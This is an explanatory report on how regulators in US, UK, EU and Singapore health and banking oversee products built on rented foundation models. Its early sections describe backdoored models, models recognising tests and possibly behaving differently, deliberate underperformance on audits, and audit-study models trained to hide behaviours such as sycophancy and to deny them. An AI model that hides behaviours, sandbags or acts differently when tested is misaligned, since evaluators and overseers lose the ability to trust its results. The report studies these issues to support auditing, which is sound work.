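A model may behave well until a rare trigger occurs. The trigger can be deliberate, as in a backdoor, where someone trains the model to misbehave only when its input contains a certain phrase. It can also be accidental. Suppose Product A makes serious errors when a consultation switches between English and Welsh, and that this happens once in 100,000 consultations at the hospitals that supplied the test cases. A random sample of 3,000 of those consultations would have a 97% chance of missing the problem. If a hospital in Wales then bought the product, errors that the test had missed could become common there.

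Test questions can also end up in the training data, so that a good score reflects memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked four base models for this on 20 public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The researchers gave each model a question and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, word for word and with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of one coding test and 85% of a set of science questions. Its average score was the highest of the four at 85.2, but fell to 68.6, the lowest, when leaked questions earned no credit. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This adjustment probably overcorrects, since a model might have answered some leaked questions correctly without having seen them.

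In a controlled experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), adding six benchmarks to a model's fine-tuning data raised its average score on them by 10.8 percentage points over a model fine-tuned on clean data. OpenAI explains in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that it stopped using this well-known coding benchmark partly because of such contamination. It also checked a sample of problems that models often failed and found that the benchmark's tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them.

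Contamination seems to matter less for the medical questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four, which suggests they had seen those questions before. But they were also accurate on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memory does not explain most of their scores. A product maker can reduce contamination by writing its own test cases and keeping them private. Regulators that publish benchmarks, as the FDA has proposed for medical devices, will find contamination harder to reduce.

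Models can also recognise tests. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which from real use. They scored each model by how often it would rank a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing would give 0.50. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newer closed models did better than its older ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the same distinction in the internal activations of all six models it examined.

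The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes one experiment in which researchers successfully trained a model to do this, and another in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. For Product A, the practical answer is to test on recordings of real consultations, with their interruptions and half-finished sentences, because the model can probably recognise invented patients more easily.

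The premise that the product stays the same is often false for rented models. Nananukul and Kejriwal recorded the exact model identifier and time of every request because providers update their models without notice. A test result applies only to the version the maker tested.

### Whether regulators need inspection

These weaknesses might suggest that no regulator should approve a product without looking inside its model. Casper and colleagues made the early case for deeper access, pointing out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, and can fine-tune the model to see whether suppressed abilities return.

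They also argue that inspection can provide evidence that a fault is absent, whereas testing can only fail to find it. Their example is a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If nobody could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be strong evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics. Such a result may be rare. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found traces of a user's gender and occupation in activations when the conversation gave clues to them. A trace does not prove that the model uses the information, so the auditor would still have to test the outputs.

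Regulators in medicine and aviation can accept products they do not fully understand. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials have found that it works, although nobody fully knows how. Aviation authorities can count the service history of existing software as evidence when an aircraft maker wants to reuse it. These precedents are good reasons not to demand a complete explanation of a model before approving a product.

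Drugs are a weaker precedent for relying on outputs alone. A drug's maker knows what is in each batch, and regulators inspect the factory and collect reports of side effects after approval. The maker of Product A does not know what went into its model and cannot visit the place where the developer trained it. The closest equivalent to a factory inspection would be a check of the developer's training data and records, which would not require interpreting the weights.

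Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that closer scrutiny calls for greater access. They do not say that inspection is necessary for every product.

### What inspection has found that output tests missed

The largest comparison so far gives only modest support to tools that read a model's internals. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

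| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Best output-only tool, in which a second AI model writes many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On the hardest models, no tool of any kind added more than about two percentage points.

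Internal access did help in some cases. One model criticised AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. When it could also see the model's active internal features, it noticed some about regulation and government, asked about them, and succeeded in 8 of 16. Yet two of the output-only tools reached 15 of 16. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No internal tool helped reveal this, but an output-only tool did by having the model write the user's side of the conversation.

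The output-only tools were more powerful than those many product makers have. Some required the agent to write the start of the model's reply or to remove the chat format, and a rented chat model may allow neither. The maker of Product A should therefore expect results closer to those for ordinary chat.

Other studies also found things that outputs could not reveal. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which auditors with black-box access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a model trained to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An AI auditor with the tool that turns activations into text, but no access to the training data, identified the motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts. Without that tool, it succeeded in less than 3%,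 even when it could read the internals in other ways. The task was harder than AuditBench's because the auditor had to explain the habits as well as notice them.

The same tool picked up signs that the model recognized a test, even when its output never mentioned one. Claude Opus 4.6 showed these signs on 16% of runs in a test for destructive actions while coding, on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, and in less than 1% of real conversations. These percentages depend on descriptions that can be wrong, and nobody can check directly what a model believes. But the signs became less common when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the measure works.

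In another case, testing found a fault and inspection helped to explain it. Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. When researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, the model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Its activations indicated that it had worked out the answer before calling the calculator and relied on that answer. A similar fault in Product A could lead it to ignore a retrieved guideline and use what it learned in training instead. Its maker could test for this by inserting altered guidelines, which requires no access to activations.

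Auditors can also misuse internal evidence. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) warns that readable output from these tools still needs checking, and examines whether audit reports rely on internal evidence from a different case. A sector regulator without its own specialists would have trouble spotting such a mistake.

For Product A, the developer's records may be more useful than the model's weights. They could show which languages the training data covered, whether it contained the exam questions that the developer cites as evidence of medical skill, and which faults internal testers had already found. The device maker could use this information to choose its own test cases, and it would not need an interpretability team to read the records.

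## The device maker's responsibility in health

Health regulators approve a finished device for a stated purpose, and the device's maker answers for every part of it. If an infusion pump stops because its battery fails, the regulator holds the company that sells the pump responsible, even if another company made the battery. The FDA takes the same view of foundation models. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps device makers through FDA review, quotes the agency as saying that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices".

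A product's stated purpose determines whether it is a medical device and largely determines how much evidence its maker needs. The same chat model can therefore be part of a regulated device at one company and an unregulated office tool at another.

### Bought-in software

Device makers rarely write all of their own software. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, calls much of the software they get elsewhere "software of unknown provenance". The term covers generally available software not developed for use in a medical device, such as an operating system, and older software without adequate development records. A chat model rented from another company fits the first description.

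A maker may use such software without knowing how its developers wrote it, but if a failure could injure someone, the maker has to do some work of its own. The table compares that work for an ordinary database and for the model in Product A, the clinical assistant.

| The device maker's task | Commercial database | Rented chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Record the supplier and exact version | The version number identifies a fixed file | The developer may alter the model behind the name |
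| Specify what the software must do in the device | Store and return records within a set time | Summarise any conversation correctly, which is hard to turn into a specification |
| Review the supplier's published list of faults | Each entry describes a particular fault | Published test scores describe general tendencies |
| Assess updates before adopting them | The maker installs an update when it is ready | An update may take effect before the maker hears of it |

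When makers classify their software by risk, the standard requires them to assume that it will fail and then consider what would happen to the patient. This suits foundation models well, since nobody can calculate the chance of a wrong summary from the model's design. The maker of Product A can still work out who would read the summary and whether that person would notice that an allergy was missing.

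Makers also have to control their suppliers. In February 2026 the FDA replaced its quality rules with a version based on ISO 13485, the international quality standard for device makers. Under the new rules, a maker must choose suppliers based on their ability to meet its requirements and check them in proportion to the risk. Where applicable, it must also get suppliers to agree in writing to announce changes in advance. A pump maker can visit its battery supplier's factory and switch suppliers if the visit goes badly, but the maker of Product A may not even have a contract with the model's developer.

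FDA guidance on off-the-shelf software accepts that a device maker gives up control over how such software develops, but still holds the maker responsible for the device's safety. The existing rules therefore cover foundation models, but they give the device maker duties it can't fully carry out without the model developer's help.

### How UpDoc limited its language model

A device maker can avoid this difficulty by giving the model very little to decide. The UpDoc app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin between appointments. A clinician first enters a treatment plan that specifies the type of insulin, starting and maximum doses, blood glucose targets and the rule for changing the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking, and the app replies with instructions.

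The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a conversation service and a clinical service, and says that the app computes insulin instructions from the clinician's settings. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* finds the same division in the company's patents, where a language model collects the patient's answers and a separate clinical algorithm calculates the dose.

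The FDA's (2025) clearance letter and attached summary describe further limits. The app cannot change a dose by more than 20% at a time unless the clinician chooses otherwise. It does not interpret symptoms. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not mention, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

These limits made it easier to compare UpDoc with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator that has no chat function. UpDoc's maker tested the software, its cybersecurity and whether patients and clinicians could use it safely, but did no clinical testing. The FDA cleared the app in December 2025.

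The conversation can still cause harm. If a patient says "one seventeen" and the app records a glucose reading of 170 instead of 117, the algorithm would calculate the dose from the wrong reading, even if it worked correctly. The 20% limit would reduce the harm, but the decision summary gives no error rate for the conversation service.

It is unclear whether UpDoc counts as a generative AI device. Neither FDA document mentions a language model. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company announced in June 2026 that its app was the first cleared software device with patient-facing language models. Three months later, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI-enabled device. This may be because the agency doesn't count a model that only collects data.

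Product A could copy this design. Its model would pick out symptoms from the consultation, and a fixed rule approved by doctors would turn them into an urgency rating. Any symptom the rule doesn't cover would go to a nurse. This design would make the product easier to approve, but it would remove much of the reason for using a general model, which is that patients describe their problems in ways no list anticipates.

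### Whether Product A is a device

Under US law, software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that the FDA does not typically regulate AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling and billing. Section 520(o) of the federal law on devices also explicitly excludes several kinds of software.

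Many companies stay on the unregulated side of this line. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that gives users personalised wellness recommendations. The company told the same publication that it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA.

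Product A's summaries may well fall outside the definition, because they replace notes the doctor would otherwise type and the doctor can correct them before signing. But a summary can do more than record what was said. The Norwegian Directorate of Health, in its account of the FDA's concerns in 2024, gives the example of a product that summarises a consultation and inserts a diagnosis nobody discussed. If the next doctor treats the patient for that diagnosis, the harm is the same as if a diagnostic device had made the mistake.

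The urgency rating is much more likely to be a device function. The law excludes some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, but only if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation and do not have to rely mainly on the software. A bare label of "routine" would fail that condition, but a rating shown with the patient's own words and the relevant guideline would have a better chance of meeting it. FDA guidance in 2022 treated time-critical decisions as poorly suited to the exclusion because the doctor has little time to check, though the agency has since relaxed parts of that guidance. The exclusion would not apply if a receptionist used the ratings to book appointments, because a receptionist is not a health professional.

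A product can contain both device and non-device functions. The FDA does not review the non-device function for its own sake, but may consider how it affects the device function. If Product A rated urgency from its own summary of the transcript, a symptom missing from the summary could lower the rating, and the FDA would have reason to examine both functions. The maker could reduce this risk by having the model rate urgency from the full transcript.

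Once the rating counts as a device, its maker needs a route to market. UpDoc's maker found a similar device to compare its product with. If the rating's maker cannot find one, it can apply through De Novo, a route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

### The FDA's two-axis risk framework

The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026 discusses how the agency might review products like this one. It is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA states that the paper proposes no policy change and does not address whether the agency already has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. The agency asked the public 26 questions and had received more than 500 comments by the 19 October deadline or soon after, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

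Formal policy could take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years after that. In the meantime, companies learned what the FDA would accept by looking at the devices it authorised. An early clearance such as UpDoc's therefore has more influence than a single clearance normally would.

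The proposed framework scores each function on two axes, how independently it acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence has four levels: giving information, directing someone towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. In the FDA examples that Innolitics gives, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, even though the software only provides information.

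*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the standard for managing device risks. Strictly, independence affects the chance that an error will reach the patient, not how often the software makes one. If Product A gives a dangerous rating in a proportion *e* of cases and staff catch a proportion *c* of those, the chance of an uncaught error is *e*(1 − *c*). If the error rate is 2% and staff catch 90% of errors, that chance is 0.2%. If staff come to trust the assistant and catch only half, it rises to 1% without any change in the software.

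Product A's rating would probably count as directing action, and the consequences could be severe. If the assistant reordered the waiting list by itself, it would move further along the first axis.

Covington notes that the FDA's framework does not explain how positions on the grid relate to the agency's three existing device classes, or how much evidence each position requires. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) carries some weight because the business group's members include both foundation model providers and device manufacturers. The Chamber supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples. It warns that if requirements jump sharply at each boundary, companies will design products to stay on the less demanding side rather than to reduce risk. It also wants the FDA to settle whether a function is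 a device before placing it on the grid, a question that remains unsettled for Product A's summaries.

### Ten elements to benchmark

Conventional testing relies on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the FDA's concern that for generative AI the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". The FDA therefore draws on how medicine assesses doctors. An exam board cannot test a candidate on every possible patient, so it tests a set of abilities and relies on supervised practice for the rest.

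The first stage would be benchmarking, which means running many standard tests outside clinical care. The FDA lists ten elements and would choose among them based on the device's purpose and risk. The last column shows how each might apply to Product A.

| Element | What the FDA would want to test | Possible case for Product A |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Sending too few or too many people to urgent care; false reassurance | A patient mentions chest pain while leaving |
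| Staying within scope | Hidden instructions, drifting conversations, needless refusals | Someone in the room tells the assistant to mark the case urgent |
| Admitting uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information | The recording cuts out during a key answer |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients | A patient on chemotherapy has a fever |
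| Gathering and analysing information | Missed possibilities and premature conclusions | The doctor's first guess turns out to be wrong |
| Calculation | Doses, units and implausible values | The transcript gives a temperature of 83°C |
| Communication | Clarity, empathy and users' tendency to over-trust | A fluent summary contains one false sentence |
| Consistency | Repeated runs, rewording, long conversations | The assistant rates one consultation ten times |
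| Performance across groups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy | The patient speaks through an interpreter |
| Acting with tools | Planning, tool errors, human checks before irreversible steps | Relevant only if the assistant can book or cancel appointments |

The FDA would apply these tests to "the final user-facing device, as configured", and not to the foundation model alone. Product A's maker could not submit the developer's scores for the model on medical exams as proof that the product's instructions, retrieval and filters work. The drawback is that each new device would need its own tests, even if ten makers used the same model.

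Whoever judges the answers should be independent of both the device maker and the model developer, and the FDA would apply this to AI judges as well as human ones. Product A's maker could not rely on a judge supplied by the developer of the product's model. A judge from another company might be legally independent and still make many of the same mistakes.

The Chamber objects to the term "competency" because passing tests could suggest a general, human-like ability that the device does not have. It would prefer tests of particular tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. The difference may be small in practice, since several of the FDA's elements are tasks of that kind. Lenz raises a harder problem. Pass marks are supposed to come from requirements the maker sets at the start of design, but the FDA does not explain how to write those requirements for a product whose outputs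 vary. Without them, a maker could report that Product A catches 97% of emergencies without anyone being able to tell whether that was enough.

### Clinical confirmation

Benchmarks do not show how a device performs among real patients and staff, so the FDA would add a second stage. It lists five methods, in increasing order of rigour:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** Product A processes real consultations from the past.
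2. **Shadow deployment.** It rates live consultations, but staff cannot see the ratings.
3. **Standardised patients.** Trained actors present cases whose correct urgency the testers already know.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge the assistant's work on real cases, with or without knowing its source.
5. **Prospective study.** Staff use the ratings in care while researchers follow the results, sometimes in a randomised trial.

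The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device, but cheaper methods would leave a gap for Product A. Shadow deployment can measure how often the rating is wrong. Because nurses don't see the rating during shadow deployment, it can't show whether they would stop questioning patients after seeing the word "routine".

The FDA suggests judging open-ended answers against the consensus of a panel of clinicians or a "median clinician in practice". Digital Health Insights quotes another option, judging the clinician and device as a team. That fits Product A best while a doctor reviews its ratings. If the hospital later lets Product A sort patients without review, the team's results will no longer apply.

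### Less certainty before approval, more monitoring after it

The paper's most consequential question may be whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring once a device is in use. The maker would periodically repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics, a consultancy, argues strongly for trading studies before approval for monitoring afterward, which its author proposed to the FDA's advisory committee in 2024. A study before approval covers one version of a product and one group of patients, and a small company may run out of money before finishing it. Monitoring continues as patients and software change, and can find failures that earlier tests didn't cover. Innolitics sells services to companies that would benefit from the trade, but its point about changing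 software is sound, particularly for a rented model.

However, monitoring finds errors only after patients have been exposed to them, and it can be slow. Suppose Product A handles 10,000 consultations a week, clinicians review a random 200, and the rate of dangerous errors rises from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The reviewers' weekly chance of seeing at least one dangerous error rises only from 18% to 45%, so they can conclude little from a single week. After ten weeks, they would expect to have found six instead of two, and might start to suspect a problem. By then, the product would have made about 300 dangerous errors, 200 more than at the old rate. Reviewing the riskiest consultations first would help if the hospital could identify them.

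It is also unclear whether the FDA will go through with it. Lenz notes that existing guidance already lets later data fill some gaps in evidence, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option. She adds that the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers. Device makers disagree with some of their own advisers about monitoring. MedTech Dive reported that AdvaMed, their trade group, has opposed universal monitoring requirements and called for a risk-based approach built on existing quality rules. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told the publication that monitoring standards are looser than they should be and that vendors do not always keep their products working well.

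### Britain, the international forum and the EU

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and the regulator work through regulatory problems on real products. Its work on intended purpose addresses a weakness of general-purpose models, which can do far more than a product's label claims. A maker can describe a product as a note-taker, but the model inside will still suggest a diagnosis if its instructions or filters allow it. UK regulators look at the product's instructions for use and promotional material as well as its label, so a narrow statement of purpose does not protect a maker that advertises broader uses.

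Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI note-taking, products that only transcribe are probably not medical devices, but products that use generative AI to summarise probably are. Product A's summaries could therefore need registration as a device in Britain but no FDA review in the United States.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum tries to reduce differences between national rules, though its documents aren't binding until a national regulator adopts them. In 2025 it published ten principles of good machine learning practice, under which makers should assess how people and AI perform together and should monitor models in use. Its April 2026 draft also takes a life-cycle approach, in which approval is one stage of oversight.

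In the EU, a medical device that uses AI may fall under both the medical device regulation and the AI Act. MDCG 2025-6, guidance from the group of national authorities that coordinates EU device rules, explains how the two fit together. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk under the AI Act if device law requires an independent body to assess it. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs this assessment, so Product A's urgency rating would very probably be high-risk. A summarising function might not be high-risk, because it could fall into the lowest device class or not count as a device at all.

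The guidance allows the maker to keep one quality system and one set of technical documents for both laws. This saves paperwork, but the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems also cover how training data is governed, and Product A's maker has never seen the data used to train its model. The guidance dates from June 2025, and the European Commission has since proposed changes to how the two laws interact.

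### Should quality rules apply to model developers?

The Consumer Technology Association (2025), a US trade group that represents several leading developers of foundation models, asked the FDA to make clear that these developers are not subject to its quality system rules. It argued that the risks depend on how each device uses a model, so the device maker should choose the safeguards. It also argued that the FDA should judge performance and pay less attention to training data, which even cloud providers may not have.

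Holding the device maker responsible would largely keep things as they are. The FDA's quality rules already exempt companies that make only components, although the agency encourages them to follow the relevant parts. The exemption also makes practical sense because, under those rules, a company is expected to design a product around its intended medical use, and the developer of a general chat model has no such use in mind. If renting a model to a hospital software company brought the developer under device law, some developers might forbid medical use.

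However, the exemption assumes that a device maker can control its suppliers. A device maker can specify the battery it needs and test each batch. It has less control over a general-purpose model, because the developer writes the specification, may change the model after the device maker has tested it, and keeps the records that would explain a failure. Performance tests do not solve this problem, because passing them does not rule out rare errors or show how a later version will perform.

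In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their tools, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. For Product A, that argument applies to both the device maker, which is best placed to evaluate the assistant, and the developer, which is best placed to evaluate the model.

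Responsibility can also shift towards the hospital. In a later letter, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) pointed out that hospitals often adapt prompts, templates and document collections, and that nobody knows when such changes turn a hospital into a manufacturer. For example, a hospital could edit one sentence in a prompt to make Product A rate fewer patients as urgent during a busy winter, which would change a safety-critical function.

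Requiring model developers to tell device makers about known faults, give notice of changes and keep old versions available seems more workable than requiring them to run a full medical quality system. The FDA has gone only part of the way, with the idea of a voluntary, confidential master file about each model. Such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its product was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

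## The regulated firm's responsibility in finance

A bank can usually start using new software without a regulator's approval. Financial regulators license the bank, then supervise it for as long as it operates. In the United States, their examiners go through the bank's records, ask how it controls its risks and can order it to correct problems they find. The bank is responsible for everything it does, including work it hires other companies to do. If a call centre it hired misleads customers about fees, the regulator raises the problem with the bank.

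The bank therefore needs no certificate before it switches on Product B, the assistant that drafts complaint replies and ranks hardship requests. Examiners can ask about Product B at any time afterwards, which is useful because the rented model inside it may change. But they examine only a small part of what a bank does, and may not look at Product B until customers have complained. US examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

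### Model risk and third-party risk

Two sets of rules can apply when a bank rents a model from a supplier. Model risk management covers whether the model suits the task, how accurate it is and when it fails. Third-party risk management covers whether the supplier can keep the service running, protect customers' data and stay in business. Large banks often give the two jobs to different departments.

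A credit model built by the bank's own statisticians raises only model risk, and a payroll company raises mostly third-party risk. A rented foundation model raises both, and it can pass the check for one while failing the check for the other. The developer of Product B's model might be well funded, secure and always online, while the model sends badly written hardship letters to the back of the queue. Another model might rank letters very well, but its developer might withdraw it at a month's notice.

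A bank's supplier team and validation team can both miss an unannounced model update. The supplier team sees that the service met its targets, while the validation team has a report on a version the bank no longer uses.

### The new US guidance on models

From 2011 to 2026, the main American text on model risk was a supervisory letter called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is known as SR 26-2. The three agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

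The basic method is still documentation, independent checks and monitoring. Banks usually validate a model before first use and keep an inventory of all their models. The people who check a model should have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. How much of this a model needs depends on how much business relies on it and what the bank uses it for.

A short section of SR 26-2 covers vendor models. The agencies accept that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods that the bank would have for its own model, but say the same principles apply. The bank should understand the vendor model's design, development data and performance, keep monitoring it, and justify any changes it makes to suit its own business. The agencies do not explain how a bank can understand development data that the vendor withholds. Under SR 11-7, banks were supposed to require vendors to provide evidence of how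 they had developed and tested the product, but SR 26-2 does not include this instruction.

It does allow other kinds of evidence. A bank that cannot usefully evaluate the theory behind a model can compare the model with others. With a rented model, it can do this by sending the same letters to several models. Comparing Product B's rankings with later events is harder, because a low rank can itself push a customer further into arrears. For a fair measure, staff would have to read a random sample of letters without seeing the rankings.

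The agencies also write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds an exception for violations of law and for "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from managing model risk badly. An examiner therefore can't criticize a bank only because it never validated a model.

The exception has since become harder to use. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC issued a final rule that defines an unsafe or unsound practice, and PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) calls the result a higher bar. The agencies wanted examiners to focus on material financial risks rather than on process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. That focus suits Product B poorly because its mistakes would mostly hurt customers. A large bank could leave several hundred people waiting for help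 without any noticeable effect on its finances.

### The exclusion of generative AI

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, or agentic AI, which can take actions as well as produce text. In a footnote, the agencies explain that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still applies to traditional statistical models and to other kinds of AI.

This produces an odd result for Product B. If the bank trained a conventional model on 50,000 of its own old letters to score new ones for urgency, SR 26-2 would apply, and the bank's validators could examine every letter in the training data. If the bank uses a rented chat model to do the scoring, SR 26-2 does not apply, although the bank knows far less about how that model works. If the chat model extracted facts from each letter and a conventional model scored them, the guidance would cover only the scoring.

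Drafting complaint replies might fall outside SR 26-2 in any case, because it produces letters, and the agencies define a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates.

The bank still has to control these tools. The same footnote refers the bank to its own general risk management and governance practices, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that generative AI remains subject to the general expectations for banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out many of the details themselves. Both are right, since a bank with no controls on Product B would have trouble defending itself, and SR 26-2 does not specify which tests would be enough.

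In April the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI (OCC, 2026). On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

The OCC has partly filled the gap for its own examiners. *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework* (OCC, 2026), published in November, lists 16 matters that examiners may consider, such as testing, human review and vendor risk. A recent executive order uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the framework covers ordinary chat models. The framework creates no obligations for banks, but Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) treats it as a guide to what examiners may ask.

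Under the framework, a bank may classify a use of AI by its consequences, how much of the decision the software makes and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. By that logic, Product B's draft replies would need lighter controls than its hardship rankings, even though the same model produces both.

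State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI, as Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). State attorneys general want Congress to go further and bring agentic AI under federal rules, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

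### The guidance on suppliers

The federal agencies' 2023 guidance on third parties does not exclude generative AI, so it applies to the company that supplies Product B's model. It covers the whole relationship: planning, choosing the supplier, negotiating the contract, monitoring and termination (regreport.info, *Guidance for risk management in third party relationships issued by agencies*, 2023). Supervisors can also test transactions to evaluate a supplier's work (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). For example, an examiner could pull 100 hardship requests from the bank's files and check how the assistant ranked them.

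This guidance may soon be replaced, because the federal agencies proposed a new version in September 2026. They have extended the comment period to 16 December, and the 2023 text stays in place until they finish the new version, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) compares the two texts. Neither is binding, and under both the bank remains liable for what its suppliers do when they carry out regulated banking work.

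Three of the changes matter for rented models. The agencies would accept that a supplier may refuse site visits or withhold information, and would let a bank decide that other factors make up for this. Examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. Banks could also work together, for example through a consortium that assesses suppliers for its members. Ten banks that rent the same chat model could then pay for one thorough examination of it, and a developer may be more willing to answer ten banks at once than a single small one. Each bank would still have to test its own instructions and documents.

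The proposal would also replace "critical activities", which include those with a significant effect on customers, with a focus on higher-risk relationships. These are relationships whose disruption could lead to a non-trivial breach of the law or materially harm the bank's finances. Product B's supplier might not qualify, because if the model went offline, staff could open the hardship requests in the order they arrived, as they presumably did before. The more serious danger is that the model keeps working but ranks people wrongly, which a definition based on disruption does not address well.

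### Britain and Singapore

CRA, an economic consultancy, says international approaches to model and AI risk are diverging. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its model risk principles, SS1/23, since May 2024. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) began consulting on its proposed AI risk guidelines in November 2025.

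| | US: SR 26-2 | UK: SS1/23 | Singapore: proposed AI guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital | All financial institutions, in proportion to their risks |
| Generative AI | Outside the scope | No exclusion | Included, along with AI agents |
| Bought-in models | Understand and monitor them as far as possible | Make sure the validation meets the bank's own standards | Assess and control the risks of third-party AI |
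| Effect of ignoring it | No criticism for that alone | Supervisors can challenge the bank | MAS can take it into account when it judges the firm's risk |

The definitions of a model also differ. The PRA counts a method as a model even if its inputs or outputs are qualitative, so a British bank would find it hard to argue that letter-sorting software falls outside the definition. The bank should also give a named senior manager overall responsibility for model risk, and the PRA can hold that person to account.

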